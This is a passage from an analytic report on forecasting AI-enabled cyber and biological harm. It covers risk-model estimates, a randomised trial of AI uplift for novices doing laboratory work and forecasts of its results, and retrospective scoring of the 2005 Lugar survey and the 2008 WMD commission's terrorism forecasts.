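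Another omission lowers the estimate. The calculation applies AI's higher success rates only to additional attempts and leaves existing criminals' success rates unchanged. Applying the higher rates to existing criminals for the first two kinds of attack would add $96.5 billion of harm, bringing the total to about $164 billion, a third of the baseline.

The estimate depends on how the developer releases the AI model. It doubles to $136 billion if anyone can download the model, falls to $39 billion if the public version has safety filters, and falls to $0.3 billion if only vetted customers can use it. These adjustments are the least certain part of the calculation because Anterola and colleagues chose them without data on how well filters or identity checks work. They present the adjustments as targets for auditors to test.

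### Whether loss data could show a 14% rise

The added harm could be anywhere from $13.6 billion to $135.8 billion, because it scales with a baseline that is uncertain roughly tenfold. The percentage increase is 14% whatever the baseline, so a forecaster should register that figure. People could check it against any loss series that captures a steady share of cybercrime, even a small share.

A rise of 14% would still be hard to detect. Losses reported to the FBI grew by about a quarter in one year, from $16.6 billion in 2024 to nearly $21 billion in 2025. If the added harm built up over three years, it would raise yearly growth by only four or five percentage points. Changes in online commerce, policing or victims' willingness to report could easily hide an increase of that size, or produce one without any help from AI.

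A better test would compare the rows of the table. Ordinary frauds should rise by 19% and the most sophisticated attacks, in the last row, by almost nothing, while a general increase in reporting would raise both. The comparison is imperfect because a few huge attacks dominate the last row and make its total jump from year to year. But if both rows rose equally, or the last row rose faster, the risk model would be wrong about where AI helps.

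The invented cyber forecast counts billion-dollar attacks. That method would not work here because nearly all the added harm comes from smaller crimes. The calculation includes only about 0.003 additional attacks a year that cost $3 billion or more. It also implies about seven such attacks a year without AI, which looks far too high given how much attention a single one receives. Anterola and colleagues chose the ten baseline figures to add up to $500 billion, and they call them illustrative. Each figure would need its own evidence before anyone registered a forecast based on it.

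Anterola and colleagues also give two very different estimates of the success rate for attacks on large firms. Their calculation uses 60%, the rate from the simulated network, but multiplying experts' estimates for each stage of such an attack gave them 8.4%. Using the lower figure would cut the $18 billion to about $2.5 billion. They point out the conflict but don't resolve it.

### Why there is no figure for biology

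Anterola and colleagues set up the same equation for biological attacks but did not put numbers in it. Records of cyberattacks roughly show how many people try, how often they succeed and what the attacks cost, so an analyst can correct a bad estimate. The modern record contains almost no sophisticated biological attacks, so all three terms are hypothetical.

They also lacked evidence on the steps that matter most. An attacker has to succeed at every stage, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage and can't exceed the lowest of them. Existing tests mostly measure knowledge, where AI already does very well. Suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of getting through the stages that require knowledge and a 1% chance of getting through those that require practical skill. Perfect advice on the knowledge stages could raise the overall chance from 0.5% to at most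 1%. A forecast would need estimates of AI's effect on the practical stages, and Anterola and colleagues found no published set that covers every stage, starts from an explicit baseline and is accepted across companies. They also warn that better laboratory automation could turn practical problems into knowledge problems, so any such set would soon need updating.

Under one proposed rule, once the estimates exist, analysts would simulate AI's effect on the chance of a successful attack. An AI model would cross the threshold if the 90th percentile of the results were above a limit registered in advance, such as a doubling of that chance. The rule is cautious because a 10% chance that the true effect was that large would be enough to cross the threshold.

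Righetti published a number for biology despite the same shortage of evidence. Both decisions make sense. A common minimum standard obliges rival companies to act, so it needs a number that they cannot dismiss as one person's opinion. A forecast with a wide interval does not have to meet that requirement.

### Asking experts about one step at a time

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe how to estimate the numbers in a risk model. They choose a few representative scenarios, because even a simple list of cyber attackers, targets and methods produces 560 combinations. They break each scenario into steps and estimate the numbers for each step assuming no AI help. Then they ask experts how each number would change if an AI model could solve test problems up to a given difficulty. The experts answer alone, discuss their answers and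 revise them. Analysts combine the results mathematically, without seeking a consensus, and run simulations to get a range for the total harm.

This takes each expert up to a month of part-time work for a single risk model, but it also makes careful review possible. In one check, the team altered three of the twelve baseline probabilities, along with the reasons for them, before sending them to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. The check had only one reviewer, but anyone who commissions a harm forecast could easily repeat it.

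In an earlier pilot, described in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) held a two-hour workshop on creating working malware, one step in an attack on a large company. Professional forecasters had already put a criminal group's chance of success at 25% without AI. The workshop's experts raised this to 30–35% with the AI models of early 2025, and to 40–65% with a model that could solve everything in Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles. Seven people answered every question, and the team discarded the answers of two experts who had misunderstood the questions.

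The condition in the last of those forecasts has more or less been met, since the best score on Cybench is now about 93%, according to Anterola and colleagues. The forecast of 40% to 65% therefore applies, but nobody can check it because criminals do not report their failed attempts to write malware. Dividing a danger into steps helps only if someone can observe the steps, so an analyst should find out which ones leave records before deciding where to divide.

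Murray and colleagues argue that if a risk model forecasts a tenfold rise in damage and consistent yearly data show no change, that is significant evidence against the model. They also want to register predictions for cyber uplift studies before the results are known, and they expect this to be the least noisy test available. One of their risk models forecasts that once AI models reach the top of a second benchmark, ransomware attacks per criminal group will rise by enough that security companies should see the change. But AI models keep improving while the data come in, so it is hard to attribute a change in crime to any one level of ability. To help with this, they suggest recording how capable the best open-weight and closed models are at each point in time.

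*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to write forecasts down soon. It reports the views of 22 specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance from a 2026 workshop on risk modelling. As attackers start to use AI for routine work, it becomes harder to observe what they would achieve without it, and eventually analysts may be able to measure the difference only in trials with volunteers. Testing a risk model against past events is also difficult, because sources disagree widely about how much damage an incident did, and vulnerability databases usually don't record whether AI played a part. Even rough baseline estimates made now, while some attackers still work without AI, are therefore worth keeping.

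### What multiplication hides

Separate parameters let people with different knowledge check different parts of a forecast. In Righetti's model, education statistics help estimate the number of science graduates, laboratory trials their success rate, police records the number of attempts, and the history of epidemics the number of deaths. When a new trial result arrives, anyone can update the success rate and recalculate. To update a survey forecast, the organiser would have to question the whole panel again, and still wouldn't know which belief had changed.

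But multiplying averages is misleading if the parameters are related. Suppose 10% of a group could carry out an attack and one person in a million would try. Multiplying gives one success for every ten million people. If everyone with the ability or the desire is in the same half of the group, then 20% of that half could do it and two in a million would try, so successes across the whole group are twice as common. Jackson and colleagues note that most current risk models treat parameters as independent and that this is rarely justified. The number of pairs that might be related grows quickly, from ten with five parameters to 45 with ten.

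Errors in the parameters can also be correlated. Suppose each of six parameters could be off by a factor of three in either direction. If the errors are independent, some cancel and the product could be off by a factor of about 15, which is close to the width of Righetti's interval for deaths without AI. If the errors all go in the same direction, perhaps because one cautious author chose every number, the product could be off by a factor of 729. Righetti's use of outside reviewers with different published views was a sensible precaution, though it would have worked better if they had made their estimates before seeing the draft.

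A risk model covers only the routes to harm that its author thought of. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that dividing an event into steps will miss some possibilities that an expert might allow for when judging the event as a whole. They add that their scenarios lean towards familiar kinds of attack and that their method probably underestimates very large losses. Righetti's model deliberately excludes states, larger groups and accidents, so its result is closer to a lower limit on the biological risk from AI than to an estimate of the total.

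A survey question about the total risk does not have this gap, so a careful forecast would use both the question and the model. The same panel could first estimate the overall chance of a human-caused epidemic, then each parameter for a lone attacker. If the overall estimate were 0.5% and the parameters implied 1% for lone attackers alone, the panel would have to change one or the other. Finding the contradiction would take an afternoon, and the panel could resolve it before registering the forecast.

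## A laboratory trial whose results were forecast in advance

Every risk model of biological attacks needs an estimate of how much AI helps people with practical laboratory work. In the summer of 2025 Active Site, a non-profit that studies AI in biology, measured this effect for beginners in a randomised trial. Before the results came in, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them and to say how different results would change their estimate of the chance of a large epidemic. The trial's outcome is only distantly related to harm, but the forecasters learned it within months.

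### 153 beginners and three tasks

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people around Boston who had almost no laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects. The study randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet and 77 to also use the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions. Everyone had four hours of training in using such models, then worked alone in an equipped laboratory, with very little instruction, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Three core tasks represented the main steps in making a virus from a known genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a low-risk virus.

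The team registered its main outcome, the share of people who completed all three core tasks, before the participants started work. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group they came from. The team registered its detailed analysis plan only after the trial had begun, and it lowered the pass mark for one task after the trial had ended. Both steps came before the analysts learned who was in which group, so neither could deliberately favour one side. But a lower pass mark raises the success rate that forecasters are trying to predict, so anyone who pairs a trial with forecasts should set the pass mark in advance.

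Five people with only the internet completed all three tasks, and four people with AI did. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate with the internet alone (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by about two and a half. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers, also gives the success rate for each task.

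| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up: handling small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% |
| Core: growing human cells | 55% | 69% |
| Core: assembling DNA | 18% | 16% |
| Core: producing a low-risk virus | 12% | 18% |
| Extra: measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but no difference was statistically significant. The cell-growing task came closest, and among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the difference on that task was significant, at 80% for the AI group against 63%. The AI group also finished that task about six days sooner. This evidence is modest because the team tested four tasks separately. If AI made no difference and the tests were independent, at least one would still appear significant about 19% of the time.

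Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). They chose this analysis after seeing the low completion rates, so it deserves less weight than the registered one. On 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the team tracked, a larger share of the AI group succeeded. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because someone who gives up early misses every later step.

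The results also show that a risk model can underestimate overall success by multiplying the success rates for separate tasks. Because participants could try to produce the virus only after successfully growing cells, a modeller might estimate the share who complete everything by multiplying just the rates for DNA and virus production. This gives 2.2% for the internet group and 2.9% for the AI group. The actual shares were two to three times as high, because the same few able people tended to succeed at every task.

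### What the panel expected

Active Site approached the Forecasting Research Institute in August 2025, the trial's final month. The institute surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median biosecurity expert's predictions fell between those of the other two groups.

| Median forecast | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
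| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The panel's forecast was roughly right for beginners working without AI but far too high for those working with it. If the true success rate in the internet group had been 12%, the chance of five or fewer successes among 76 people would have been about 9%, which is low but not remarkable. If the true rate in the AI group had been 27%, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 would have been about one in a million. At the superforecasters' 16%, it would have been only 0.4%. The medians leave out the range each forecaster thought possible, but the miss for the AI group is too large to attribute to chance in the laboratory.

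The virologists' forecast success rates were the furthest from the truth, perhaps because people who do this work every day forget how hard it was to learn. But their forecasts of 40% with AI and 30% without imply that AI would make success 1.3 times as likely, very close to the pooled estimate of 1.4, while the superforecasters' medians imply a doubling. This suggests that the virologists misjudged novices' ability more than the effect of AI. The evidence is weak, because there were only 17 virologists and the institute warns that the differences between the groups are noisy.

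The trial's designers predicted the results less accurately than the panel did. They planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and concluded that 75 people in each group would give a 90% chance of detecting the difference. The same calculation with the superforecasters' medians gives about 280 in each group. At the observed success rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A forecasting survey costs far less than a trial, so there is a good case for running one before choosing the trial's size.

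Hong and colleagues note that forecasters also tend to overestimate the effects of experiments in social science. If that bias carries over to AI, a developer who commissions forecasts of uplift should expect them to be too high on average. Measuring the bias over several trials would be better than guessing at a correction from one.

### How far the trial moved opinion

The institute also asked the panel how much various trial results would change their forecast of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, a question that surveys of AI risk almost never include. Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered a second survey, after seeing the real results and each other's forecasts. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial best, it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

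A fall of a third is a large response to one experiment. By comparison, someone who thinks yearly risks of 1.5% and 0.3% are equally likely should lower their average estimate by only about 4% after ten years without an epidemic. This comparison makes the trial look better than it should, because the forecasters were reporting opinions and nobody can check whether the outbreak risk really fell by a third. Still, it shows that a well-chosen experiment can change a forecast much sooner than waiting for the harm can.

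The panel forecast an annual outbreak risk of 0.3%, 0.7% or 1.3% if a repeat of the trial with 2026 models found a success rate of 5%, 25% or 50%, respectively. A government that would accept a risk of 0.3% but not 0.7% would set its threshold somewhere between a 5% and a 25% success rate, and everyone could see why. The difference of 0.4 percentage points amounts to one more outbreak every 250 years, which nobody could confirm by counting outbreaks, but a laboratory can measure the success rate in a summer.

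The forecasts are not fully consistent. Before the results, the median forecaster expected 27% of the AI group to succeed and put the outbreak risk at 0.3%. When the panel was asked to assume a 25% success rate, the median risk was 0.7%. Assuming a result they already expected should not have made forecasters much more worried. Part of the gap may be legitimate, because the second question also fixed the internet group's success rate at 5%, which implies a fivefold uplift, whereas the panel had expected the rate to roughly double. Comparing medians can also mislead, since the median forecaster may differ from one question to the next. But it is also possible that many forecasters had not connected the success rate to the outbreak risk until the institute asked them to, in which case their 0.3% was not a considered estimate.

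Estimates of outbreak risk also moved closer together in the second survey. The institute sees this as a sign that information builds consensus, and it may be. But the panel saw the trial results and the other forecasts at the same time, so some of the agreement could come from people adjusting their estimates to match the group. Showing the other forecasts to only half the panel would separate the two effects.

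### An early link in the chain

The trial measured whether beginners could do certain laboratory tasks. It did not cover finding materials, setting up a laboratory or anything an attacker would have to do afterwards. Hong and colleagues supplied the equipment, kept the tasks separate and simplified some of them. They warn against concluding that successful participants could have carried out a whole project alone. The panel seems to have understood this, because after the results it lowered its forecasts of beginners' ability to build a virus much more than its forecasts of an outbreak.

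Even so, the trial is relevant to decisions developers had already made. Its participants could use Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had begun treating as above its lower biological threshold a month before the trial started. For the last two weeks they could also use GPT-5, which OpenAI treated as High. The developers probably took these precautions before the models could give beginners dangerous help with lab work. The difference between the two groups was −1.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval of very roughly −10 to +7, which is hard to reconcile with the ten-point rise that Luca Righetti proposed as a threshold. The comparison is only approximate, because Righetti had science graduates and a harder task in mind.

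It can be reasonable for a threshold to take effect early. Righetti, who was also a senior author of the trial, argues in a post for METR (2026) that companies should build safeguards before a trial shows that they need them, because recent biology filters probably took teams of engineers months to develop. This argument is strong for filters but much weaker for a halt in training, because each month of halting too early burdens everybody.

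The trial may also have underestimated what AI can do for a determined person. Participants had 156 hours in total and could not study the tasks outside the sessions, while an attacker could take a year. Some of the AI group hardly used the models, and 40% never uploaded a photograph for advice. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. However, those who used the models most did no better at growing cells than the rest of the AI group, which counts against the idea that more effort with the same models would have changed the result.

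Beginners may be the wrong people to study, because most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed worried more about sophisticated attackers, such as a resentful virologist, than about novices. Righetti says that the trial directly addressed one kind of threat, and that trials with teams of experts will be much harder to run, partly because success at new research is hard to define. A forecast attached to Anthropic's or OpenAI's upper biological threshold would need a trial with teams of experts.

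### Bad advice or clumsy hands

When the results appeared, some people took them as proof that laboratory work depends on skills that no text can teach. Others replied that the models of mid-2025 were not good enough. Better models would remove the second obstacle but not the first.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues, 2026), a joint project of SecureBio and the research institute RAND, tried to settle the matter by examining the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. It focused on the DNA task, part of which needs only a computer. The original count put 56 people in the AI group as having chosen suitable materials, and only 12 of them completed the task, so practical skill looked like the main barrier. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 people had used a plan that could have worked. Twelve successes out of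 29 is 41%, about twice the rate the original count implied. The models had often given wrong advice, and 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes.

By a rough calculation, if better advice had given a workable plan to all 60 people in the AI group who requested materials, and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 would have completed the DNA task. A third of the original 12 went on to complete all three core tasks. If the same share of the 25 had done so, about eight people out of 77, or 10%, would have finished everything. This estimate is probably generous, because the people who found a workable plan may have been more able to begin with. But it assumes improvement in only one part of one task, and better models could help with the others too.

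### Nothing to compare with 7%

After seeing the 2025 results, the panel predicted that 7% of the AI group would succeed if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% if it did so in 2030. Both forecasts look too low. Half of the forecasts for 2026 lay between 6% and 7.5%, a narrow range for people who had just been wrong by a factor of five, and the rough figure of 10% lies well outside it. The rise from 7% to 11% implies growth of about 12% a year over a period in which the models will change enormously.

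No repeat with 2026 models appears to be public, so neither forecast can be checked yet. Active Site has said that it intends to repeat the trial. The AI company Reflection reported in November 2026 that its laboratory trials were at an early stage. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) also covers a completed trial, but the novices in that one only wrote plans. Transformer reported in February that leading AI companies were investing in laboratory trials, but doubted whether companies racing each other would take enough care over them. Britain's AI Security Institute has also studied novices in the laboratory. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that novices can succeed at hard tasks with a language model, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. This seems to conflict with Active Site's trial, but the report gives no success rates and no comparison group for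 that claim. People who persist with a model may also persist with the experiment, which could explain the link between use and success.

METR's post proposes running a large trial about every six months. The first one cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for over a year, and Righetti thinks skilled staff are scarcer than money. Most of the costs are fixed, so adding another model to a trial is cheap. Between trials, the developer would rely on quicker tests, and it would tighten its safeguards if a trial turned out badly. Righetti acknowledges that this works only for releases a company can partly reverse, which excludes models that anyone can download.

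Frequent trials would also have to be larger. In a repeat of the same size, the AI group would average five or six successes if the true rate is 7% and eight or nine if it is 11%, and chance could easily produce either count in either case. To have an 80% chance of telling the two rates apart, Active Site would need about 290 people in the AI group. Forecasting an easier task as well, such as growing cells, would give a quicker answer. Most importantly, somebody has to promise to run the trial, because a forecast about an experiment that nobody performs never resolves. The forecast for 2026 is about to expire that way. A halt agreement that used such forecasts would need to fund the trials in advance.

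### Late on tests, early at the bench

Forecasters have underestimated AI's abilities in biology in one case and overestimated them in another. The July 2025 survey's median forecast for when a model would match the best virologists on a written test was more than five years too late. The later panel expected models that could do this to help beginners a great deal by mid-2025, but the models helped at most a little.

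The panels were different, but both errors could come from assuming that test scores and practical help rise together. People who had seen models beat virologists on paper would expect a novice with the same models to do well at the bench. On a set of computer-based biology problems, novices with models of the same generation were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. AISI found that non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for a virology experiment. The best estimate of the improvement with AI at the bench is smaller, a factor of 1.4.

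The size of that gap is uncertain because the studies measured different things. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, warns against comparing their uplift estimates directly. It recommends that future studies measure information gathering, planning, troubleshooting, physical work and recovery from failure separately. This would show which steps AI has already made easy, and a risk model could use a separate estimate for each.

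The gap makes it hard to choose what a threshold should measure. A threshold based on written tests would have taken effect in April 2025, well before anyone could show a large benefit in the laboratory. A threshold based on laboratory trials would be better targeted but slow, since four new leading models came out while Active Site's trial was running. A developer could use both, and register a forecast of how many months will pass between a model first matching experts on written tests and beginners using such models doing five times as well in the laboratory as beginners without them. By the end of the trial, this delay had already lasted four months. Trials every six months would show when it ended.

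## Forecasts of mass-casualty terrorism after their deadlines

The people who forecast the results of Active Site's trial learned within months how far off they had been. Forecasts of attacks take years to check, and the forecasts of AI-enabled epidemics have not yet reached their deadlines. But in 2005 and 2008 American officials published forecasts of terrorism with nuclear, biological and other weapons of mass destruction, and those deadlines have passed. These forecasts are a good test of what an absence of attacks can prove when nobody has set rules for judging it.

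### What 85 experts expected in 2005

Richard Lugar chaired the US Senate's Foreign Relations Committee and had spent years on programmes to secure Soviet weapons. In late 2004 and early 2005 he sent a questionnaire to 132 security specialists. The 85 who replied included a former defence secretary and a former CIA director. *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (2005) names them but does not show who gave which answer. For each kind of attack, the table gives the question's key words and the average probability, with the median in brackets.

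| Kind of attack | Wording | Next 5 years | Next 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | "an attack involving a nuclear explosion occurring somewhere in the world" | 16.4% (10%) | 29.2% (20%) |
| Biological | "a major biological terrorist attack that inflicts numerous fatalities" | 19.7% (10%) | 32.6% (20%) |
| Chemical | "a major chemical weapons terrorist attack that inflicts numerous fatalities" | 20.1% (15%) | 30.5% (15%) |
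| Radiological | a terrorist dirty bomb "that affects a major portion of a city" | 27.1% (25%) | 39.8% (40%) |

Lugar warned that the four risks could not be combined by formula because they were not independent. He still wrote that the answers suggested a combined risk "as high as 50%" over five years and "as much as 70%" over ten. Booker, Baxter and Scouras re-analyzed the answers for the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory in *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2024) and could not reproduce either figure from the averages or medians.

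Lugar's staff probably combined the medians roughly as if the risks were independent, which he had told readers not to do. That method gives 48% over five years and 67% over ten. The ten-year median for chemical attacks also looks like a misprint, because by Booker and colleagues' count only about 35 of the 80 experts answered below 20%, so the median should be at least 20%. With that correction, the ten-year figure becomes 69%. If the four risks rose and fell together, the combined figure could be as low as 40%, the largest single risk.

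The environmental group Bellona soon misreported the 70% figure in a headline as the chance of a nuclear terrorist act. Baxter, Booker and Scouras (2024) list the article in an appendix on how others used the survey.

### Scoring the quiet years

According to Booker and colleagues, none of the attacks in the table had happened by 2024. They used two methods to calculate how likely that was, given the experts' answers.

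Booker and colleagues began with the ranges in which Lugar had grouped the answers. They counted an expert who put the five-year risk at 10% to 19% as having said 15%, which makes the chance of no attack 0.85 over one five-year period and 0.85⁴, or 0.52, over four. For an expert in the 50% to 59% range, the chance of four periods without an attack is only 0.04. They concluded that good predictors would mostly have answered below 10%.

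The other calculation takes the average answer as λ, the expected number of attacks per period, and uses e^(−λ) as the chance of no attacks. Over three five-year periods, this gives 0.61 for nuclear attacks (e^(−3 × 0.164)) and 0.44 for radiological ones. Over a single ten-year period, it gives 0.75 for nuclear attacks and 0.72 for biological ones. The published ten-year figures for chemical and radiological attacks are both 0.82, but the method should give 0.74 and 0.67.

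Booker and colleagues call the experts' predictive ability poor and the five-year forecasts "no better than flipping a coin", which is too harsh. The actual record is unsurprising under a forecast that gave it a chance of about one half, but that doesn't make the forecast a coin toss. They also compare these chances with the share of experts who answered exactly 0%, which was at most 5%, as if 0% were the only correct answer. An expert who gave a 29% chance of a nuclear attack also gave a 71% chance to the actual outcome, which was no attack. Applying five-year answers to fifteen or twenty years also assumes a constant risk, which nobody had forecast.

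Booker and colleagues present these calculations as illustrations and say that judging the experts was not their goal. In a more useful calculation, they treated the spread of answers as a starting belief and updated it on the absence of attacks. This lowered the average estimate of the ten-year risk of a nuclear attack from 29.2% to 23.2%, so someone who trusted the experts in 2005 should still have been worried in 2015.

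The four questions make a stronger test together. If the risks are independent, the experts' averages give a 20% chance that none of the attacks happens in ten years. Lugar published no baseline to compare this with, but an invented sceptic who put each risk at 5% would have given an 81% chance. The likelihood ratio is about 0.25, so a reader who thought the experts and the sceptic equally likely to be right should have lowered the probability that the experts were right from 50% to 20%. The absence of attacks is therefore real evidence against the experts, even though their averages imply only about 1.6 attacks, well below the three that would make seeing none surprising. If the risks rise and fall together, the probability that the experts were right falls only to 39%.

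Ten years without a nuclear attack could refute outright only the forecasts of 100%, which four experts had given. Lugar had promised not to attribute answers, so nobody knows who the four were, and they could go on advising governments without damage to their reputations. Researchers later asked his office for the raw answers without names, but the office declined, citing privacy. A registry could have given each expert a code number and published all the answers, so that readers could at least see whether the same few people gave the highest figures.

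### The forecast that clearly failed

Lugar also asked how many countries without a working nuclear weapon would acquire one. The average answer was 1.8 within five years, 4.0 within ten and 7.5 within twenty. The correct answer for all three periods is one or zero, depending on whether North Korea counts as a new nuclear state. It held its first nuclear test in October 2006, but it had announced in February 2005 that it already had nuclear weapons. No other country acquired one in those twenty years.

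Of the 77 experts who gave a ten-year forecast, 69 expected at least two new nuclear states, and 60 of 63 expected the same over twenty years. If countries acquired weapons independently, the chance of one or fewer new nuclear states would be 9% with four expected and about 0.5% with 7.5 expected. The real chance is somewhat higher because one country's bomb can prompt its neighbours to build their own, so acquisitions tend to cluster. Even so, this outcome is much stronger evidence against the experts' forecasts than the absence of attacks, and these forecasts could be checked within twenty years rather than centuries.

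The failure should probably have lowered the estimated risk of a nuclear attack too, since many experts feared that new nuclear states would pass weapons to terrorists or lose control of them. But nobody had recorded how much that risk depended on the number of new states, so the experts could admit the error without changing their forecast of an attack. The attack forecast also received more attention. Booker and colleagues found 51 documents that cite the ten-year forecast of a nuclear attack and 13 that cite the ten-year forecast of new nuclear states.

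### Whether Ghouta counts

On August 21, 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, a rebel-held area outside Damascus. Estimates of the death toll range from several hundred to more than 1,400. United Nations inspectors confirmed the sarin but had no mandate to say who had fired the rockets. The United States, Britain and France blamed the Syrian government, while Syria and Russia blamed the rebels.

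The attack was major, involved chemical weapons, killed numerous people, and happened within ten years, so it clearly meets every part of Lugar's chemical question except the word "terrorist". Lugar asked separately whether terrorists or a government would be more likely to carry out a nuclear attack, so he evidently regarded them as different. On that reading, an attack by the Syrian government does not count, though this one would if the government's own account were true. Some people would also call any gassing of civilians terrorism, whoever ordered it.

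The most sensible verdict is that Ghouta does not count, and Booker and colleagues imply this by writing that no such attack has occurred. If a judge did count Ghouta, the record of one chemical attack and nothing else would have a probability of 8.8% under the experts' averages and 4.3% under the invented sceptic's forecast. The experts' chance of being right would then rise from 50% to 67% instead of falling to 20%. Whether the decade supports the experts or the sceptic therefore depends on how the judge reads one undefined adjective.

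A judge would also have to settle less famous cases. In 2007, insurgents in Iraq, who were certainly terrorists in Lugar's sense, blew up trucks carrying chlorine. The explosions caused most of the deaths, though, and Lugar had not said whether deaths from the blast would count or how many deaths are "numerous".

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had much better rules. Its organisers asked about biological attacks that kill at least 1,000 or 100,000 people, with separate questions for states and non-state actors. Williams explains that they defined a non-state actor as any person or group without a direct, official affiliation to a recognised government. The definition is imperfect, since it would count an unofficial militia fighting for a government as a non-state actor. But a judge could apply it to Ghouta in a few minutes once the facts about the rockets were settled.

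### Why the answers ran high, and who noticed

Carl Bialik argued in the Wall Street Journal in 2005 that arms experts have "a natural bias toward overstating risk", because greater risk makes their expertise more valuable. Michael Krepon, a historian of arms control and one of the 85 experts surveyed, gave a kinder explanation in *Experts Predict 2010 Will Be Terrible* (2009). He quoted the political scientist Richard Betts, who said that the question interests people who are inclined to worry about it. Krepon also wrote that 2010 would have to be "a very gruesome year" for the five-year estimates to be valid. This was a mistake, because the median expert had put the risk of a nuclear attack at 10% and would have expected 2010 to pass without one. If a respondent could misread the forecast this way, other readers probably did too.

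The format may have added to the problem. Booker and colleagues found that about 12% of answers about attacks fell between 50% and 59%, compared with about 4% in each neighbouring range. Many experts had probably written 50%, which people often use to mean that they don't know. Almost everyone also answered almost every question, though few people can be experts on nerve agents, smuggled uranium and disease at once. The kind of weapon and the length of the period explained only 8% of the variation in the answers. The rest presumably came partly from how worried each expert was in general.

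Lugar had said that his survey was not a scientific poll and that he wanted to draw attention to the danger. Booker and colleagues found 119 documents that had cited it by mid-2023, only 14 of which openly criticised its methods. They found little evidence that it had changed minds or policy, and no official policy document from Congress or the executive branch that referred to it. When the deadlines passed, there was no policy to reverse, and citations dwindled to one in 2021 and none in 2022.

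### "Unless the world community acts"

In 2007 Congress created a commission on preventing the spread of weapons of mass destruction and their use by terrorists. Former senators Bob Graham and Jim Talent led the nine-member commission, which interviewed more than 250 officials and experts in six months. Its report, *World at Risk* (2008), forecast that terrorists would "more likely than not" use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere in the world by the end of 2013, "unless the world community acts decisively and with great urgency". The commission thought a biological weapon more likely than a nuclear one. The director of national intelligence endorsed the forecast within a month.

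No attack of the kind most readers had in mind took place. An attack would have proved the commission right, but the lack of one doesn't prove it wrong, because the commission predicted an attack unless the world acted decisively. Its defenders can say that the world did so, and the commission never defined decisive action.

The vague condition makes the years without an attack weaker evidence against the commission's forecast. As an invented example, suppose "more likely than not" means 60% if the world does not act, and that acting would cut the risk to 10%, while a sceptic puts the risk at 10% whether or not the world acts. A 50% belief in the commission's forecast should then fall to 31% if everybody agrees that the world did not act, and to 42% if there is an even chance that it acted. If the world clearly acted, the belief should stay at 50%.

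The commission itself supplied some evidence that the condition had not been met. In January 2010 its two leaders published a report card with 17 grades for the US government. They wrote that the risk had "continued to grow" since the forecast, and gave an F, meaning no attention or action, for the ability to respond quickly to a biological attack, but they credited President Obama with substantial effort on nuclear weapons. The report card partly closes the loophole, but its grades cover only one government and stop four years before the deadline. The F is also for limiting the damage of an attack, which would make one less likely only by deterring attackers.

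The report card also loosened the forecast. Graham and Talent now allowed that luck might reduce the risk, for instance if terrorist groups became less hostile or an attack failed in execution. Both possibilities are reasonable, and any forecast below 100% allows for them, but naming them after making the forecast invites people to use them as excuses if it fails. Graham and Talent also warned of an attack within "a very few years" that "will fundamentally change the character of life for the world's democracies", whereas the original forecast had required only that terrorists use a weapon of mass destruction.

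There was already disagreement about how small an attack could make the forecast true. Henry Sokolski, one of the nine commissioners, told the Arms Control Association for *WMD Commission Issues Findings* that the forecast relied on a government estimate, which counted a single letter killing one or several people as an attack. A few weeks earlier, Graham had pointed out that letters sent in 2001 killed five people but also cost the government and the economy billions of dollars. In spring 2013, at least two Americans mailed letters containing a biological toxin to President Obama, and nobody died. By Sokolski's account, the forecast would have come true if one of those letters had killed someone. It is also unclear whether a chemical attack by terrorists would have counted, because Congress had asked the commission to study chemical weapons but the commission's report covered only biological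 and nuclear ones.

Other critics objected to the probability. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complained that in over 100 pages the commission never explained how it had arrived at "more likely than not". The report card later gave four reasons: terrorists were seeking such weapons, the weapons suited their tactics, their networks were growing more capable, and the materials were spreading. These are good reasons to worry, but they would support a forecast of 5% as easily as 60%.

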